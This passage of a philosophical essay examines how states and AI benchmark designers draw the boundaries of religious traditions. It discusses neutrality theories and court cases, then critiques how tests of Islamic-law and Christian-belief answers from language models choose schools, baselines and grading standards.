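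Patten's own proposal is neutrality of treatment, which requires the state's policies to be equally accommodating to rival conceptions of the good. He distinguishes this from neutrality of justification, which concerns the state's intentions in adopting a policy, and neutrality of effect, which concerns the effects it can expect the policy to have. If the state taxes the goods used in one way of life at 15% and those used in a rival one at 25%, it violates neutrality of treatment even if its reason was neutral and nobody changes their way of life. If a town opens a field to any team that signs up, it satisfies the requirement even if there are too few cricketers for a match.

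He describes three strategies for treating people neutrally, and each suggests something the clerk could do:

- The state can withdraw and leave the matter to general rules. The clerk could abolish the Muslim seat.
- It can provide something that nearly everyone values, such as a fire service. The clerk could offer a seat to any association with a hundred members.
- It can help each group in its own way, as when a town that builds a skateboard park also builds a swimming pool. The clerk could give each congregation a seat under the congregation's own name.

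Patten calls the last strategy evenhandedness, a word that Joseph Carens uses for an alternative to neutrality. All three strategies would spare the city a quarrel, but under each the clerk no longer decides who is a Muslim. A town can build both a pool and a skateboard park, but the clerk cannot accommodate both congregations' views of who qualifies for a single seat reserved for Muslims, because her list must either include a person or leave him out.

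Patten might still defend the open register, since it gives both congregations the same right to sign up, just as the town gives both kinds of player the same right to the field. He bases neutral treatment on the liberal value that people should have a fair opportunity to pursue the conception of the good they hold, and he does not claim that this value is itself neutral. People who aim to deny others that opportunity have no claim to neutral treatment for that aim. On this view, the larger congregation has no valid complaint that the register lets the smaller one in.

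The larger congregation could answer that guarding the name of Islam is part of the life it wants to lead. Opening the register frustrates that aim, but closing it frustrates the smaller congregation's aim. The cricketers cannot make this complaint, because none of them thinks softball players are pretending to be cricketers. Giving each congregation a fair opportunity to pursue its own conception therefore does not settle which of them should give way.

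### Two standards for reasons

The legal scholar Steven D. Smith (1998), in *As Square a Circle as Possible*, an extract from his book *Foreordained Failure*, argues that religious neutrality isn't a coherent aim. It makes sense to ask a student who can't draw a perfectly straight line to draw one as straight as possible, but not to ask for a circle that is as square as possible. Smith thinks that asking a government to be as neutral as possible is like asking for the square circle.

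Johnson (1997), who reviewed Smith's book, quotes its main argument, which is that religious and secular groups disagree about God, human nature and the proper role of government, and any theory of religious freedom needs premises about these matters. Whichever theory a government adopts will fit some groups' premises and contradict others', so the government has preferred some groups before it decides any case. Johnson gives the example that a theory treating religious belief as a free choice will look mistaken to people who believe they were predestined to hold their faith. He accepts much of Smith's argument but denies that it makes theories of religious freedom hopeless. He would ask when neutrality is possible and whether it is worth having.

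Smith also conflates two standards that a reason might have to meet. A reason is *independent* if it meets the test of neutral justification and so assumes no faction's view of the tradition. A reason is *acceptable to all* if every faction could accept it, given its own beliefs.

A coin toss between two lists of Jews meets the first standard, because the toss doesn't depend on a theory of Judaism. It fails the second if one faction believes that God has decided who is a Jew. An official might instead register a child as Jewish because both parents are practising Jews whose status no movement questions. Orthodox, Conservative and Reform Jews could all accept this reason, but it isn't independent, because it assumes that Jewishness passes by descent. It also doesn't help with disputed members, such as M, the boy whom JFS turned away, because the beliefs that factions share usually don't settle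 the cases they disagree about.

Smith shows, at most, that no reason is acceptable to everyone. The clerk's reason for an open register was that city staff are not competent to examine anyone's faith. A congregation that expects rulers to defend true religion will reject this reason. But her premise is about government rather than membership, the subject of step 5, so she has not assumed that the smaller congregation is Muslim.

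The two subjects are not always separate. Secular and Orthodox Jews in Israel disagree about how much the state should leave to rabbis, and this is partly a disagreement about whether the Jews are primarily a nation or a religious community. An Israeli official who takes a position on the state's competence may therefore also be taking one on Judaism. Step 5 is true in such a case because the two subjects overlap in this dispute, not because every reason must have premises that somebody rejects.

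Smith's second argument affects boundaries more directly. People often call one policy "more neutral" than another, and he suspects they do so by tacitly assuming that only some groups count. In a society much like colonial America, where nearly everyone is Protestant, a subsidy for all Protestant churches could seem neutral to Protestants because they would have left Catholics, Jews and Muslims out of the comparison.

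Anyone who wants a rule to be neutral between a tradition's factions has to avoid deciding in advance which groups count as factions. An official who consults only the Orthodox, Conservative and Reform movements has already ruled that Messianic Jews, a disputed group, are not a faction of Judaism. This is a much bigger problem for the second standard, which requires a reason to be acceptable to every faction, than for the first, which requires it to be independent of their views. She can't tell whether every faction could accept a reason until she knows which factions there are. But she can often tell that a reason is independent by examining the reason itself. If it contains no claim about Judaism, it doesn't assume any group's view of Judaism, including the views of groups she has never heard of.

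### Who decides what is religious

The political theorist Cécile Laborde presents another difficulty in *Liberalism's Religion* (2017), which she summarises in Global Dialogue's *Minimal Secularism* (2023). She thinks state officials must justify their actions with accessible reasons, meaning reasons that citizens can debate with one another, so officials may not justify coercion by citing personal revelation or the authority of a sacred text. This standard is less demanding than requiring reasons acceptable to all, because people can debate a reason that some of them reject.

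But Laborde doesn't think liberal principles alone settle where religion's domain ends. John Locke gave the state authority over civil interests and left the salvation of souls to individuals, which raises the question of who decides what counts as civil or spiritual. In disputes over church autonomy, education or discrimination, for example, liberal principles allow several answers. She thinks the democratic state then has the final say, within the limits of basic rights. A commentary on the book, *State Sovereignty, Associational Interests, and Collective Religious Liberty*, objects that people can agree about who has the final say and still disagree about which of its decisions are legitimate.

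An official who draws a boundary for a secular purpose must first decide that the purpose is secular. The commentary discusses Siebenhaar, a childcare assistant in Germany whom a Protestant kindergarten dismissed because she was active in another religious body, the Universal Church. She had committed to the Protestant Church's ethos, and in 2011 the European Court of Human Rights sided with the employer. Someone who says that her religion was irrelevant to looking after children has already rejected one account of what the kindergarten is for.

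Laborde's own solution gives religious groups some control over their boundaries. According to the commentary, she would have let JFS turn away children whom it did not consider Jewish, because associations have an interest in living by their own commitments. She also thinks courts should defer to a group's reading of its own doctrine. An official could apply this policy to both an Orthodox school and a Reform school without deciding which was right about M. It is less clear how the policy fits her view that organisations lose such exemptions once they claim to serve the public, since JFS was state-funded.

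Deference also requires someone to speak for the group. The commentary raises the question of who defines a group's purpose when its members disagree, and how many of them have to share it. For a single school, the governing body is an obvious answer. Neither Judaism nor Islam as a whole has a governing body that every faction accepts, so deferring to the tradition means choosing a body that some factions reject.

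### Moving to a more general category

Koppelman agrees with Smith that every kind of neutrality rests on some view of what is good, but he doesn't think this makes neutrality useless. According to a Commonweal review of one of his books, anyone who invokes neutrality has to explain what they are neutral between and what baseline they are using. Koppelman describes American law as treating religion in general as valuable while refusing to take a position on contested religious questions. Congress can exempt Quakers from fighting because it thinks religious conscience deserves respect, without deciding whether the Quakers are right about war.

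He lists several arguments for keeping some questions out of politics, such as that officials are likely to get them wrong or that the controversy would threaten civil peace. None of these arguments is neutral at the most abstract level, because each depends on some idea of the good. A boundary dispute may not require neutrality at that level, because the factions of a tradition can agree on a premise that is controversial in the wider society. An atheist will deny that religion is valuable, but the clerk's two congregations agree that it is, so she can rely on that premise without favouring either of them.

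The clerk could therefore replace "Muslim" with a more general category. If the city exempts places of worship from a tax, both congregations benefit and nobody has to decide whether the smaller one is Muslim. But this creates a new boundary, and a meditation centre or a humanist hall may fall outside it and have to pay the tax. Koppelman calls the people who do not fit a system's rules its "remainder", and he describes how American religious neutrality has changed repeatedly to cope with new remainders.

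This solution works only when the more general category is enough for the task. Saudi officials who admit only Muslims to Mecca cannot replace "Muslim" with "religious person" without abandoning the rule. Starting from an agreed list doesn't help them either, for a reason Koppelman himself gives when discussing moral pluralism. From the fact that a set contains A to W, we can't infer whether X belongs in it. The Amman Message's list of eight schools of law leaves the status of Ahmadis open in this way.

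### Boundaries drawn for one purpose

Step 5 does not hold for every rule, because an official can apply a faction's view of the tradition without relying on its truth. Suppose a woman leaves money to "the Jews of Leeds" and explains in an attached letter that she means everyone whom the city's Orthodox rabbis recognise as Jewish. The judge uses the Orthodox definition because the woman was entitled to leave her money to whomever she liked. If the letter had named Reform rabbis, the judge would have used their definition instead.

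Without the letter, the judge has the harder task of working out what the woman meant by "Jews". If the woman never thought about disputed cases, there may be no answer to find. Lord Halsbury had a similar problem with the donors to the Free Church of Scotland.

Other boundaries can also take their reason from a purpose, though each leaves a faction something to object to.

| Boundary | Reason taken from its purpose | What a faction can still object to |
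|---|---|---|
| Title deed | The building belongs to whoever the documents say owns it | The documents omit an authority that the members took for granted |
| School place | The school wants children who will take part in its religious life | The school was founded for children who would not otherwise take part |
| Survey | People who accept a label tend to vote alike | Reporters drop the definition and write about the whole movement |

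A faction can fairly reject the reason given for a boundary if the stated purpose already assumes that boundary. JFS wanted to teach Judaism to Jewish children. That purpose cannot justify an Orthodox definition, because a Masorti school could state the same purpose and count M as Jewish. Whether the Law of Return has the same problem depends on why the state gives Jews a right to immigrate. If the reason is refuge from persecution, Israel could admit anyone whom persecutors would treat as a Jew, and that rule requires no view of Judaism. If the reason is to gather the Jewish people in their homeland, officials must still decide who belongs to the Jewish people.

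Several rules can also serve the same purpose. In the Vineville case, the aim of settling ownership without examining doctrine ruled out Halsbury's method, but it was compatible with either deferring to the presbytery or reading the deeds. In Patten's theory, a state that burdens people's religious commitments needs an especially strong reason and should use the least burdensome means available. By that standard, a faction has a fair complaint if another rule would have served the purpose as well and burdened it less. Lord Hope and Lord Walker made much the same complaint about JFS.

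Factions also have grounds to object when a boundary is used outside its purpose. The Fort Worth ruling was about property, but it also settled which group could use the diocese's name. Patten observes that when a state refuses to accommodate some commitments, it can signal that the people who hold them are less than full members of the political community. Someone whose membership in a religion is disputed can receive a similar message about his place in it.

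However, a faction cannot fairly reject a reason just because the faction loses as a result. A congregation that signed a clear deed, and had a real chance to change it, has little basis for complaint when a judge enforces it. A strict movement has equally little basis for objecting to a survey of people who say they are born again, provided the pollster reports only that they say so. Such boundaries are easiest to defend when nobody presents them as boundaries of the tradition.

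### When the question is what the tradition teaches

The reply from neutral reasons fails when someone simply asks what a tradition teaches. Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "What does Islam say about music?" The developer has many independent reasons for shaping the answer, such as users' preference for short answers and the wish to avoid giving offence. These reasons may affect the answer's length and tone, but they do not determine whose opinions are Islam's. Similarly, an exam board needs consistent marking, but a marking scheme on which Islam forbids music would be as consistent as one on which Islam permits it.

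Sometimes the user supplies a purpose. A woman choosing songs for a wedding that her Deobandi in-laws will attend needs to know what Deobandi scholars hold, and the chatbot can tell her without deciding whether they are right. If she asks only what Islam says, the purpose is to describe Islam's teaching correctly, and the factions disagree about what that teaching is.

The developer could try the other standard and include only what every faction accepts, but that answer would leave out music. She could instead report the view of most Muslims or of the best-known scholars, and she might have an independent reason for choosing that group, such as the availability of good survey data. But the data would only support a claim about the people surveyed. To present their view as Islam's teaching, she would also have to assume that their views define Islam, and strict factions deny that a majority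 can settle what God requires.

Step 5 is therefore correct for this task, although it was false for the will. The judge could follow a definition she did not share because the money was the woman's to give. The factions within Islam also recognise an author whose intention would settle the matter, but they disagree about what he intended and who is qualified to say.

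## Tests of AI on Islamic law

When a user asks for a ruling without naming a school of Islamic law, a chatbot may present one school's answer as if every Muslim accepted it. Researchers have begun to measure which schools language models favour in such cases. To do this, they need a list of schools and must decide what a model that favoured none of them would do.

### Eight hundred questions with four right answers

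The four main Sunni schools (Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali) agree on many points but often give different rulings on the same question. *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) uses these differences to test models for favouritism. Most of its 10,013 multiple-choice questions, all in Arabic, test knowledge of the Qur'an, hadith or law. But on 800 of the legal questions, each of the four options is correct according to a different Sunni school. Neither the questions nor the options name the schools. The researchers count how often a model picks each school's ruling and treat 25% per school as unbiased.

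One sample question concerns a previously married woman who wants to marry without a guardian. Under the Hanafi option, the marriage is valid and the guardian can only object. Under the Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali options, which are worded slightly differently, it is invalid. A model that favoured no school would therefore answer "invalid" three times out of four. If the researchers had counted rulings instead of schools, the fair share of each answer would have been half. The fair share also depends on which schools are included. Most jurists of the Ja'fari school, the largest Shi'i one, also let a previously married woman arrange her own marriage, so adding that school would raise the fair share of "valid" from one in four to two in five.

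The instructions tell the model to choose "the correct answer" and reply with a single letter, although every option is correct. In ordinary use, a chatbot could explain that the schools disagree, so users may see something different from what the test measures, which is the ruling a model picks when it has to choose one. The researchers also set each model to return its most likely answer every time, so a slight preference that recurs across many questions counts as much as a strong one.

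All the rulings come from one encyclopedia, *Jurisprudence According to the Four Schools* by Abd al-Rahman al-Jaziri, which al-Azhar commissioned. The choice of book determined which schools the test could cover. OpenAI models extracted the rulings and checked them against the text, and one of them, GPT-5.1, also drafted the questions. One professor of comparative jurisprudence at al-Azhar reviewed a sample of 213 legal questions and approved 207. Three needed small changes, and the professor rejected three, two of them because they credited a ruling to the wrong school. Misattributions at that rate would affect only about eight of the 800 questions, too few to produce a large bias. Relying on one book is a more serious limitation. Abdelaal and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out regional variations and minority opinions within each school. Each option therefore depends on al-Jaziri's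 judgment of what a school teaches.

### Checking the results

The researchers tested 26 models between December 2025 and March 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Flash divided its choices almost equally among the four schools. GPT-5.1 picked the Hanbali ruling 35.6% of the time, and models specialised in Arabic picked the Hanafi one 32–33% of the time.

An even result does not prove that a model treats the schools fairly. Because the researchers shuffled the options, a model that always answered "A" would also choose each school about 25% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash is unlikely to have ignored the content of the options, since it got 89% of the ordinary legal questions right. But it could still have chosen Hanafi rulings more often on marriage and Maliki rulings more often on prayer, and these differences could have cancelled out in the total.

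The published statistics are inconsistent. Abdelaal and colleagues use a chi-squared test, which squares the gap between the actual and expected number of answers for each school, divides by the expected number, and adds up the results. With 800 answers, the expected number is 200 per school. GPT-5.1's Hanbali share of 35.6% is about 285 answers, which contributes (285 − 200)² ÷ 200, or about 36. The shortfall among the other three schools adds at least 12, so GPT-5.1's chi-squared statistic should be at least 48.

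Testing 26 models makes it more likely that one will look biased by chance, so the researchers apply a stricter threshold, which works out at about 15. They report that only Claude Opus 4.5 passes it, with a score of 16.06. But by the calculation above, GPT-5.1 would pass easily, and so would an Arabic model that chose Hanafi rulings 32% of the time, since its score would be at least 21. A score of 16.06 from 800 answers also means that Claude Opus 4.5 chose no school more than about 31% of the time, which is closer to equal shares than the result reported for GPT-5.1. The claim that only Claude Opus 4.5 passes could be right if the test counted fewer than about 250 of GPT-5.1's answers, but the paper describes 800. If the test counted all 800, at least one of the published figures is wrong.

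Abdelaal and colleagues suggest that the Arabic models' preference may come from training data from the Gulf, "where Hanafi jurisprudence predominates". This is doubtful, because the Hanbali school is the traditional one in Saudi Arabia and Qatar, while Hanafi law is strongest in Turkey, Central Asia and South Asia. Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues (2025) give a more plausible explanation in *Sacred or Synthetic?*. They think the web has more material from the Hanafi school than from any other.

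More accurate models tended to divide their choices more evenly between schools, and Abdelaal and colleagues suggest that advanced reasoning may reduce bias. The correlation is only moderate, and GPT-5.1 ranked sixth of the 26 models for accuracy.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all released newer models since the study. In March, *IslamicMMLU Leaderboard* (Magdy, 2026) announced a public leaderboard that accepts new models, so the rankings can change. The percentages above are best read as results from early 2026.

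### What other tests include and measure

Atif and colleagues cover the same four Sunni schools in their benchmark, FiqhQA, but name the school in each question. They took 120 questions, mostly about worship, from the Kuwaiti Fiqh Encyclopedia and asked for each school's answer in Arabic and English, for a total of 960 items. One question is whether to hold a funeral prayer for someone whose body is absent. Malik and Abu Hanifa, the founders of the Maliki and Hanafi schools, held that Islam does not prescribe it, while the founders of the other two schools held that it does.

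In a test of this kind, a model favours no school if it is equally accurate on all of them. In English, OpenAI's GPT-4o was fully correct on 56% of the Hanafi questions and 37% of the Maliki ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 50% on Hanafi law and 34% on Maliki law in Atif and colleagues' table, although they write that it did not show this disparity. They also say they know the Hanafi school best and corrected several entries where they noticed problems, so their answer key may be more reliable for that school.

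IslamicMMLU's ordinary legal questions also measure accuracy by school, so they provide a check. On them, GPT-4o did *worst* on Hanafi law, at 76%, and best on Hanbali law, at 84%. The two tests differ in language, topics and format, so both results could be right, but any claim about which school GPT-4o knows best has to specify the test.

A model could also be equally accurate about all four schools and still favor one, for example by giving the Hanafi ruling whenever the user names no school.

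*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) extends the boundary to seven schools. Its 718 questions come from 38 legal works: ten Hanafi, eight Maliki, six Hanbali, five Shafi'i, four Ja'fari, three Zaydi and two Zahiri (spelled "Thahiri" in the Amman Message). The seven schools are the Message's eight without the Ibadi. In one table, the paper classes them as four Sunni schools and three Shi'i ones, but only the Ja'fari and Zaydi schools are Shi'i.

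Their benchmark measures whether answers are correct, whether they contain invented details and whether the model accepts false claims in the question, not which school a model prefers. GPT-5 did best, with 68% of its answers correct and invented content in 21%. Of 51 questions with false claims, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the claim in four and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B in 44. Some of these claims assign a book to the wrong school, for instance by calling a Hanafi work Maliki. Malaysian scholars whom Elmahjub and colleagues cite recommend that AI systems name the school they follow, but this helps only if they name the right one.

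Schools with more works in the benchmark carry more weight, so a model that knew only Hanafi books would probably do better than one that knew only Zaydi books. Elmahjub and colleagues made sure that every school had some coverage, but they say the larger Sunni schools have more works because more of their texts are digitised. They add that the distribution makes no claim about any school's doctrinal importance. Their reason is neutral between the schools, but the result still favours those whose texts are most accessible.

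Each of the 88 questions in *SectEval* (Maheshwari, Gajkeshwar and colleagues, 2026) offers only two answers, one Sunni and one Shi'i. *SectEval* describes one model's results in English, 50.4% Sunni answers and 49.6% Shi'i, as "near-perfect neutrality", although it also reports that only 10–15% of Muslims are Shi'i. Many of the leanings it describes are too small to mean much. With 88 questions, choosing answers at random could easily produce the 56% Shi'i share that it reports for DeepSeek-V3 in English.

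Telling the models where the user was from had a much larger effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave Sunni answers 9% of the time to a user from Iran and 64% of the time to one from Saudi Arabia. The answers for Iran look extremely biased compared with equal shares, but about right given that Iran's population is overwhelmingly Shi'i. A Sunni in Iran might disagree that they are about right.

The boundary can be even narrower. *A Multi-Task, Multi-Discipline Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Gaben, Sbahi and colleagues, 2026) presents IslamicTurathBench, which has 3,465 questions on seven fields of Islamic scholarship. All six of its source works on jurisprudence are by Shafi'i authors. Gaben and colleagues say they do not claim to cover every school, but a developer who quoted a model's "jurisprudence" score would be quoting its score on Shafi'i law.

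| Test | Schools or branches | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| IslamicMMLU | Four Sunni schools | Which school's ruling a model picks when the question names none, and its knowledge of each school |
| FiqhQA | The same four | Accuracy when the question names the school, and willingness to say "I don't know" |
| IslamicLegalBench | Five Sunni schools and two Shi'i ones | Knowledge of legal texts, invented content and acceptance of false claims |
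| SectEval | Sunni and Shi'i Islam | Which branch's answer a model picks |
| IslamicTurathBench | Shafi'i works, in its questions on jurisprudence | Knowledge of classical scholarship |

### One set of answers and three baselines

Suppose researchers give a model 1,000 questions with seven options each, one per school in IslamicLegalBench. The model picks each of the four main Sunni schools 22% of the time, the Ja'fari school 8%, and the Zaydi and Zahiri schools 2% each. The researchers could compare these results with equal shares for four schools, equal shares for seven, or each school's share of adherents. The last column of the table uses invented figures for adherents, chosen so that Shi'is make up 13% of the total.

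| School | The model's answers | Equal shares, four schools | Equal shares, seven schools | Shares by adherents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanafi | 22% | 25% | 14.3% | 40% |
| Maliki | 22% | 25% | 14.3% | 18% |
| Shafi'i | 22% | 25% | 14.3% | 25% |
| Hanbali | 22% | 25% | 14.3% | 4% |
| Ja'fari | 8% | Not listed | 14.3% | 12% |
| Zaydi | 2% | Not listed | 14.3% | 1% |
| Zahiri | 2% | Not listed | 14.3% | Almost none |
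| Answers that would have to change | – | None | 31% | 25% |

For the four-school baseline, the researchers remove the last three options. If the model's relative preferences stay the same, each remaining school gets 22 of every 88 answers, or 25%, and the model looks perfectly fair. On the seven-school baseline, it strongly favours the four main Sunni schools, and 31% of its answers would have to move from them to the other three to make the shares equal. On the adherents baseline, its main fault is giving the Hanbali school more than five times its share and the Hanafi school about half of its share.

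No model could satisfy all three baselines. If a model's answers exactly matched each school's share of adherents, it would give the Hanafi school 46% of its answers on the four-school test and look heavily biased. A model that gave all seven schools equal shares would pass both equal-share tests but fail the one based on adherents, because it would pick Zahiri rulings as often as Hanafi ones.

Giving every school an equal share favors small schools, while giving shares in proportion to adherents treats individual Muslims equally and so favors large schools. The second method also requires counting each school's adherents, which again raises the pollster's problem of whom to include.

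None of the baselines measures how well a model serves a particular user. Abdelaal and colleagues worry that a Maliki given answers biased towards the Hanbali school may adopt rulings her own tradition does not endorse. But a model that scored a perfect 25% on their test would still pick another school's option for her three times out of four. In the invented population, a model that always gave the Hanafi ruling would match the user's own school 40% of the time, while the model in the table would do so only about 20% of the time. The most one-sided model would therefore suit more users, at least on questions where every school rules differently. A model that asked the user which school she follows would do better than either.

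### Neutral within a list

Once researchers have fixed a list of schools and a share for each, they can measure how far a model departs from those shares. This tests neutrality within the list, which is useful because a developer may not know that a model leans towards one school. But counting a model's answers cannot establish that the list itself is neutral, meaning that the choice of schools does not favour a faction. In the example, a model that never picked a Ja'fari ruling and a model that picked one as often as any other could both get perfect scores on the four-school test. A developer who trained a model to pass that test would have no reason to notice if its Ja'fari rulings disappeared.

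Abdelaal and colleagues say that their benchmark covers only Sunni Islam and omits Ja'fari, Zaydi and Ismaili perspectives. They write that this limits its applicability "to approximately 15% of the global Muslim population", but they presumably mean that it does not apply to that 15%. They do not mention the Ibadis, whom all five tests leave out. They plan to add Shi'i schools, and Magdy asks for help with that work in the announcement.

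A test of four Sunni schools can be a fair test of Sunni law, as long as the result is reported with that limit. But the benchmark and its leaderboard are called IslamicMMLU, and someone who sees only a model's rank will probably conclude that the model is good or bad at Islam in general.

A longer list would include more Muslims, but it would also change what counts as fair to those already on it. An equal share for the Hanafi school is 25% on a list of four, 14.3% on a list of seven and 12.5% on the Amman Message's list of eight. The Shi'i share varies even more. If every option gets an equal share, Shi'i answers should make up none of the total on IslamicMMLU, 29% on a test of IslamicLegalBench's seven schools and 50% on SectEval. Under this rule, a faction's share grows when someone divides it into more entries. *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends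 that Islamic models include various legal traditions "whenever possible", which leaves developers to decide how to divide those traditions and which ones to include.

Even a complete list of schools would assume that schools are the right units. Many Salafis think Muslims should take rulings directly from the Qur'an and hadith instead of following a school. Their conclusions sometimes match Hanbali ones. If a model had learned such a ruling from a Salafi preacher, IslamicMMLU would count the model as favouring the Hanbali school.

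## Christian benchmarks for AI

The tests on Islamic law are designed to measure favouritism without favouring any school on their lists. Two Christian organisations instead grade AI models by Christian beliefs and publish which beliefs those are.

### Seven questions from the Keller Center

The Gospel Coalition is an American network of evangelicals, mostly in the Reformed tradition that goes back to John Calvin. Its Keller Center for Cultural Apologetics released a benchmark in September 2025. According to The Gospel Coalition's *AI Christian Benchmark*, seven scholars graded seven AI systems by hand on seven questions people often google. The questions are who Jesus is, what the gospel is, whether God exists, why he allows suffering, whether Jesus rose from the dead, whether he was a real person and whether the Bible is reliable. The testers used free versions of the systems and added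 no context.

A score of 65 or more broadly reflects the fourth-century Nicene Creed, and a score of 80 or more reflects The Gospel Coalition's own Foundation Documents and the historic Protestant confessions. In the executive summary of *AI Christian Benchmark*, Graham ranks DeepSeek R1 first with 64, tied with the search service Perplexity after rounding. Gemini 2.5 Flash (61), GPT-4o (59), Grok 4 (52), Claude 4 Sonnet (50) and Llama 3.7 (40) follow. No system's average score reached the Nicene threshold, although the full report describes the top two as broadly consistent with the creed.

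The scores seem to measure more than accuracy. The Gospel Coalition grants that GPT-4o gave brief answers consistent with the creed, but criticises it for placing them among Muslim, Jewish and secular views. The Gospel Coalition also sorts the systems by whether their answers guide readers towards Christian faith or away from it. A model could therefore describe Christian belief correctly and still score poorly for presenting it as one belief among several.

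Graham blames the differences on the companies' alignment teams, the staff who train models to behave as the company wants. He says no other theory can explain why such similar systems answer so differently. But Perplexity searches the web and draws on several models, and the other systems differ in size and training. Some models opened most of their answers to a question with nearly the same sentence, which may be a sign of deliberate training but doesn't show that alignment caused the ranking.

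Graham and Noble (2026) report that Chinese models no longer beat American ones on theology. Their *Benchmark Chrétien de l’IA 2026*, the French version of the second edition, covers 46 models.

### Gloo's two sets of criteria

Gloo, a company in Colorado, sells AI tools to churches. More than 140,000 churches, ministries and charities use its technology, according to CBS News' *Colorado church using artificial intelligence to connect with congregation*. Gloo therefore has a commercial interest in finding that general-purpose models serve Christians badly. When it announced its benchmark, it said that its own tuned models scored more than 30 points higher on faith. Its research paper is a better guide than the announcement to what the benchmark measured.

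*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (Skytland, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 807 questions about character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. About 43% have a fixed right answer. The rest call for judgment or advice, and the model gets no instruction to answer as a Christian. AI judges, each playing an expert in one of the seven areas, score the open answers against a rubric. Gloo runs the whole test once with general criteria and once with Christian ones. Judges can also score answers to questions outside their own area, so budget advice may gain or lose points on faith.

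In December 2025, 20 models averaged 78 on the general criteria and 61 on the Christian ones. Every model scored lower on the Christian criteria, by 10 to 22 points. The average for faith fell from 79 to 48, while the average for health fell by only five points.

Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (2026) gives June results for 36 models. GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.2 scored highest on the Christian criteria, at 78, four points below their general scores, while Anthropic's models dropped 16 to 19 points. The faith gap was still 30 points. Gloo doesn't give an overall average drop for June, but its averages for the seven areas imply a drop of about 14 points. Gloo thinks the narrowing came mainly from testing different models.

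Some individual scores are hard to trust. GPT-5.2 scored 66 in the paper and 78 in June, and Gloo does not explain the difference. GPT-5.1's accuracy on character questions with fixed answers fell from 87% to 38% between the two rounds. The faith judge rated 24% of one model's answers from other areas as relevant in December and 39% in June, and Gloo says it doesn't know why.

Both judges, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, are OpenAI models, and so are the models with the smallest drops. The judges may favour answers that resemble their own. Skytland and colleagues compared the two judges with each other, but that comparison cannot detect a preference they share. However, OpenAI's models lost 14 to 17 points in December, about as much as other developers' models, so a constant preference would not explain their lead in June.

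### Who counts as Christian

Skytland and colleagues define their standard in three ways. Their introduction describes a framework of values that major Christian traditions share, with the Bible accepted as canonical and true. Their design principles add the historic creeds and moral teaching. An appendix bases the whole standard on the Nicene Creed, as Catholics, Orthodox and Protestants have received it. These descriptions, and The Gospel Coalition's higher threshold, would admit different groups.

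| Group | Accepts the Bible as true | Accepts the Nicene Creed | Accepts the Protestant confessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presbyterians | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Catholics | Yes | Yes | No |
| Orthodox Christians | Yes | Yes, without a later Western addition | No |
| Latter-day Saints | Yes, where the translation is correct | No | No |
| Jehovah's Witnesses | Yes | No | No |
| Unitarians | Some do | No | No |

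The Nicene Creed says that the Son is of one being with the Father. Latter-day Saints believe that the Father and the Son are separate beings united in purpose. Jehovah's Witnesses believe that God created Jesus before everything else. Unitarians traditionally deny the Trinity, and many Unitarian Universalists today do not call themselves Christians.

Few of Gloo's questions are likely to expose this boundary. The paper's example of a high-scoring answer about forgiving a friend cites Ephesians and suggests prayer and a talk with a pastor or counsellor. A Latter-day Saint or a Jehovah's Witness could accept nearly all of it. The Gospel Coalition, by contrast, asks who Jesus is. A Witness who answered from his own beliefs would contradict the creed and presumably score below 65.

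Skytland and colleagues try to avoid sectarian disputes by leaving out topics on which there is no wide Christian consensus, such as church government and the sacraments. Groups that call themselves Christian also disagree about the Trinity, but the benchmark treats it as common ground. Numbers alone don't explain these choices. Those who deny the Trinity are a small minority, but Catholics and Orthodox Christians, who usually count seven sacraments, together outnumber Protestants, and the sacraments are still left out. In effect, the benchmark excludes a topic if Catholics, Orthodox and Protestants disagree about it. Much like the parties invited to Amman, each of the three has a veto that other groups lack.

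### A high-scoring answer about the gospel

The question "What is the gospel?" shows how The Gospel Coalition's two thresholds apply to Catholics. The systems scored highest on this question, averaging 66. To satisfy the creed, an answer would have to say roughly that the Son of God became human, died and rose again for our salvation, and offers forgiveness and eternal life. A Catholic, an Orthodox priest and a Presbyterian could all write that.

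The Gospel Coalition's report gives the threshold of 80 but not the rubric behind it, so any account of what earns the extra points is partly a guess. The Protestant confessions it names teach justification by faith alone, so a high-scoring answer would probably have to say that Jesus took the punishment for our sins, that God accepts as righteous anyone who trusts in Jesus, and that good works result from this acceptance but don't contribute to it.

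Catholics agree that nobody earns the grace that begins salvation. But the Council of Trent, answering the Protestants in 1547, denied that faith alone justifies. It taught that God also makes people inwardly righteous, ordinarily through baptism, that they cooperate with his grace, and that they can lose it through grave sin. An answer that explained this well might score above 65 but never reach 80. The scholars who would grade it work for or belong to Protestant institutions, judging by the biographies in the report, though The Gospel Coalition calls the group diverse.

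An answer could try to satisfy both sides. In 1999 Catholic and Lutheran representatives signed a joint declaration that God accepts people by grace, through faith in Christ and not because of their merit. Graders who thought the declaration blurred the issue might still mark such an answer down.

Gloo's approach of leaving out the disputed topic also treats the two sides differently. Suppose a man asks how God can forgive him for cheating on his wife. An answer of the kind Gloo rewards would quote Scripture and tell him to repent, pray and see a pastor. Most Protestants would find it complete, but a Catholic would notice that it omits confession to a priest, which the Catholic Church requires for a sin this serious. If the rubric doesn't mention sacraments, the judge has no basis for marking the answer down for that omission.

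### Whether it helps to declare a standpoint

Skytland and colleagues call neutrality an impossible ideal. They say their scores measure agreement with a stated framework, not correctness, and they invite other traditions to build their own tests. Someone who rejects the framework can read its definition and discount the result. Stating the framework openly is more honest than presenting equal shares for four Sunni schools as fairness to Islam, and it doesn't require anyone to find reasons that all factions accept.

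But Gloo declares its standpoint mainly in relation to people outside Christianity. Among Christians it again claims neutrality, since Skytland and colleagues say the benchmark is designed not to privilege any denomination. That claim raises the same problems as before about who has a veto and what happens to the sacraments.

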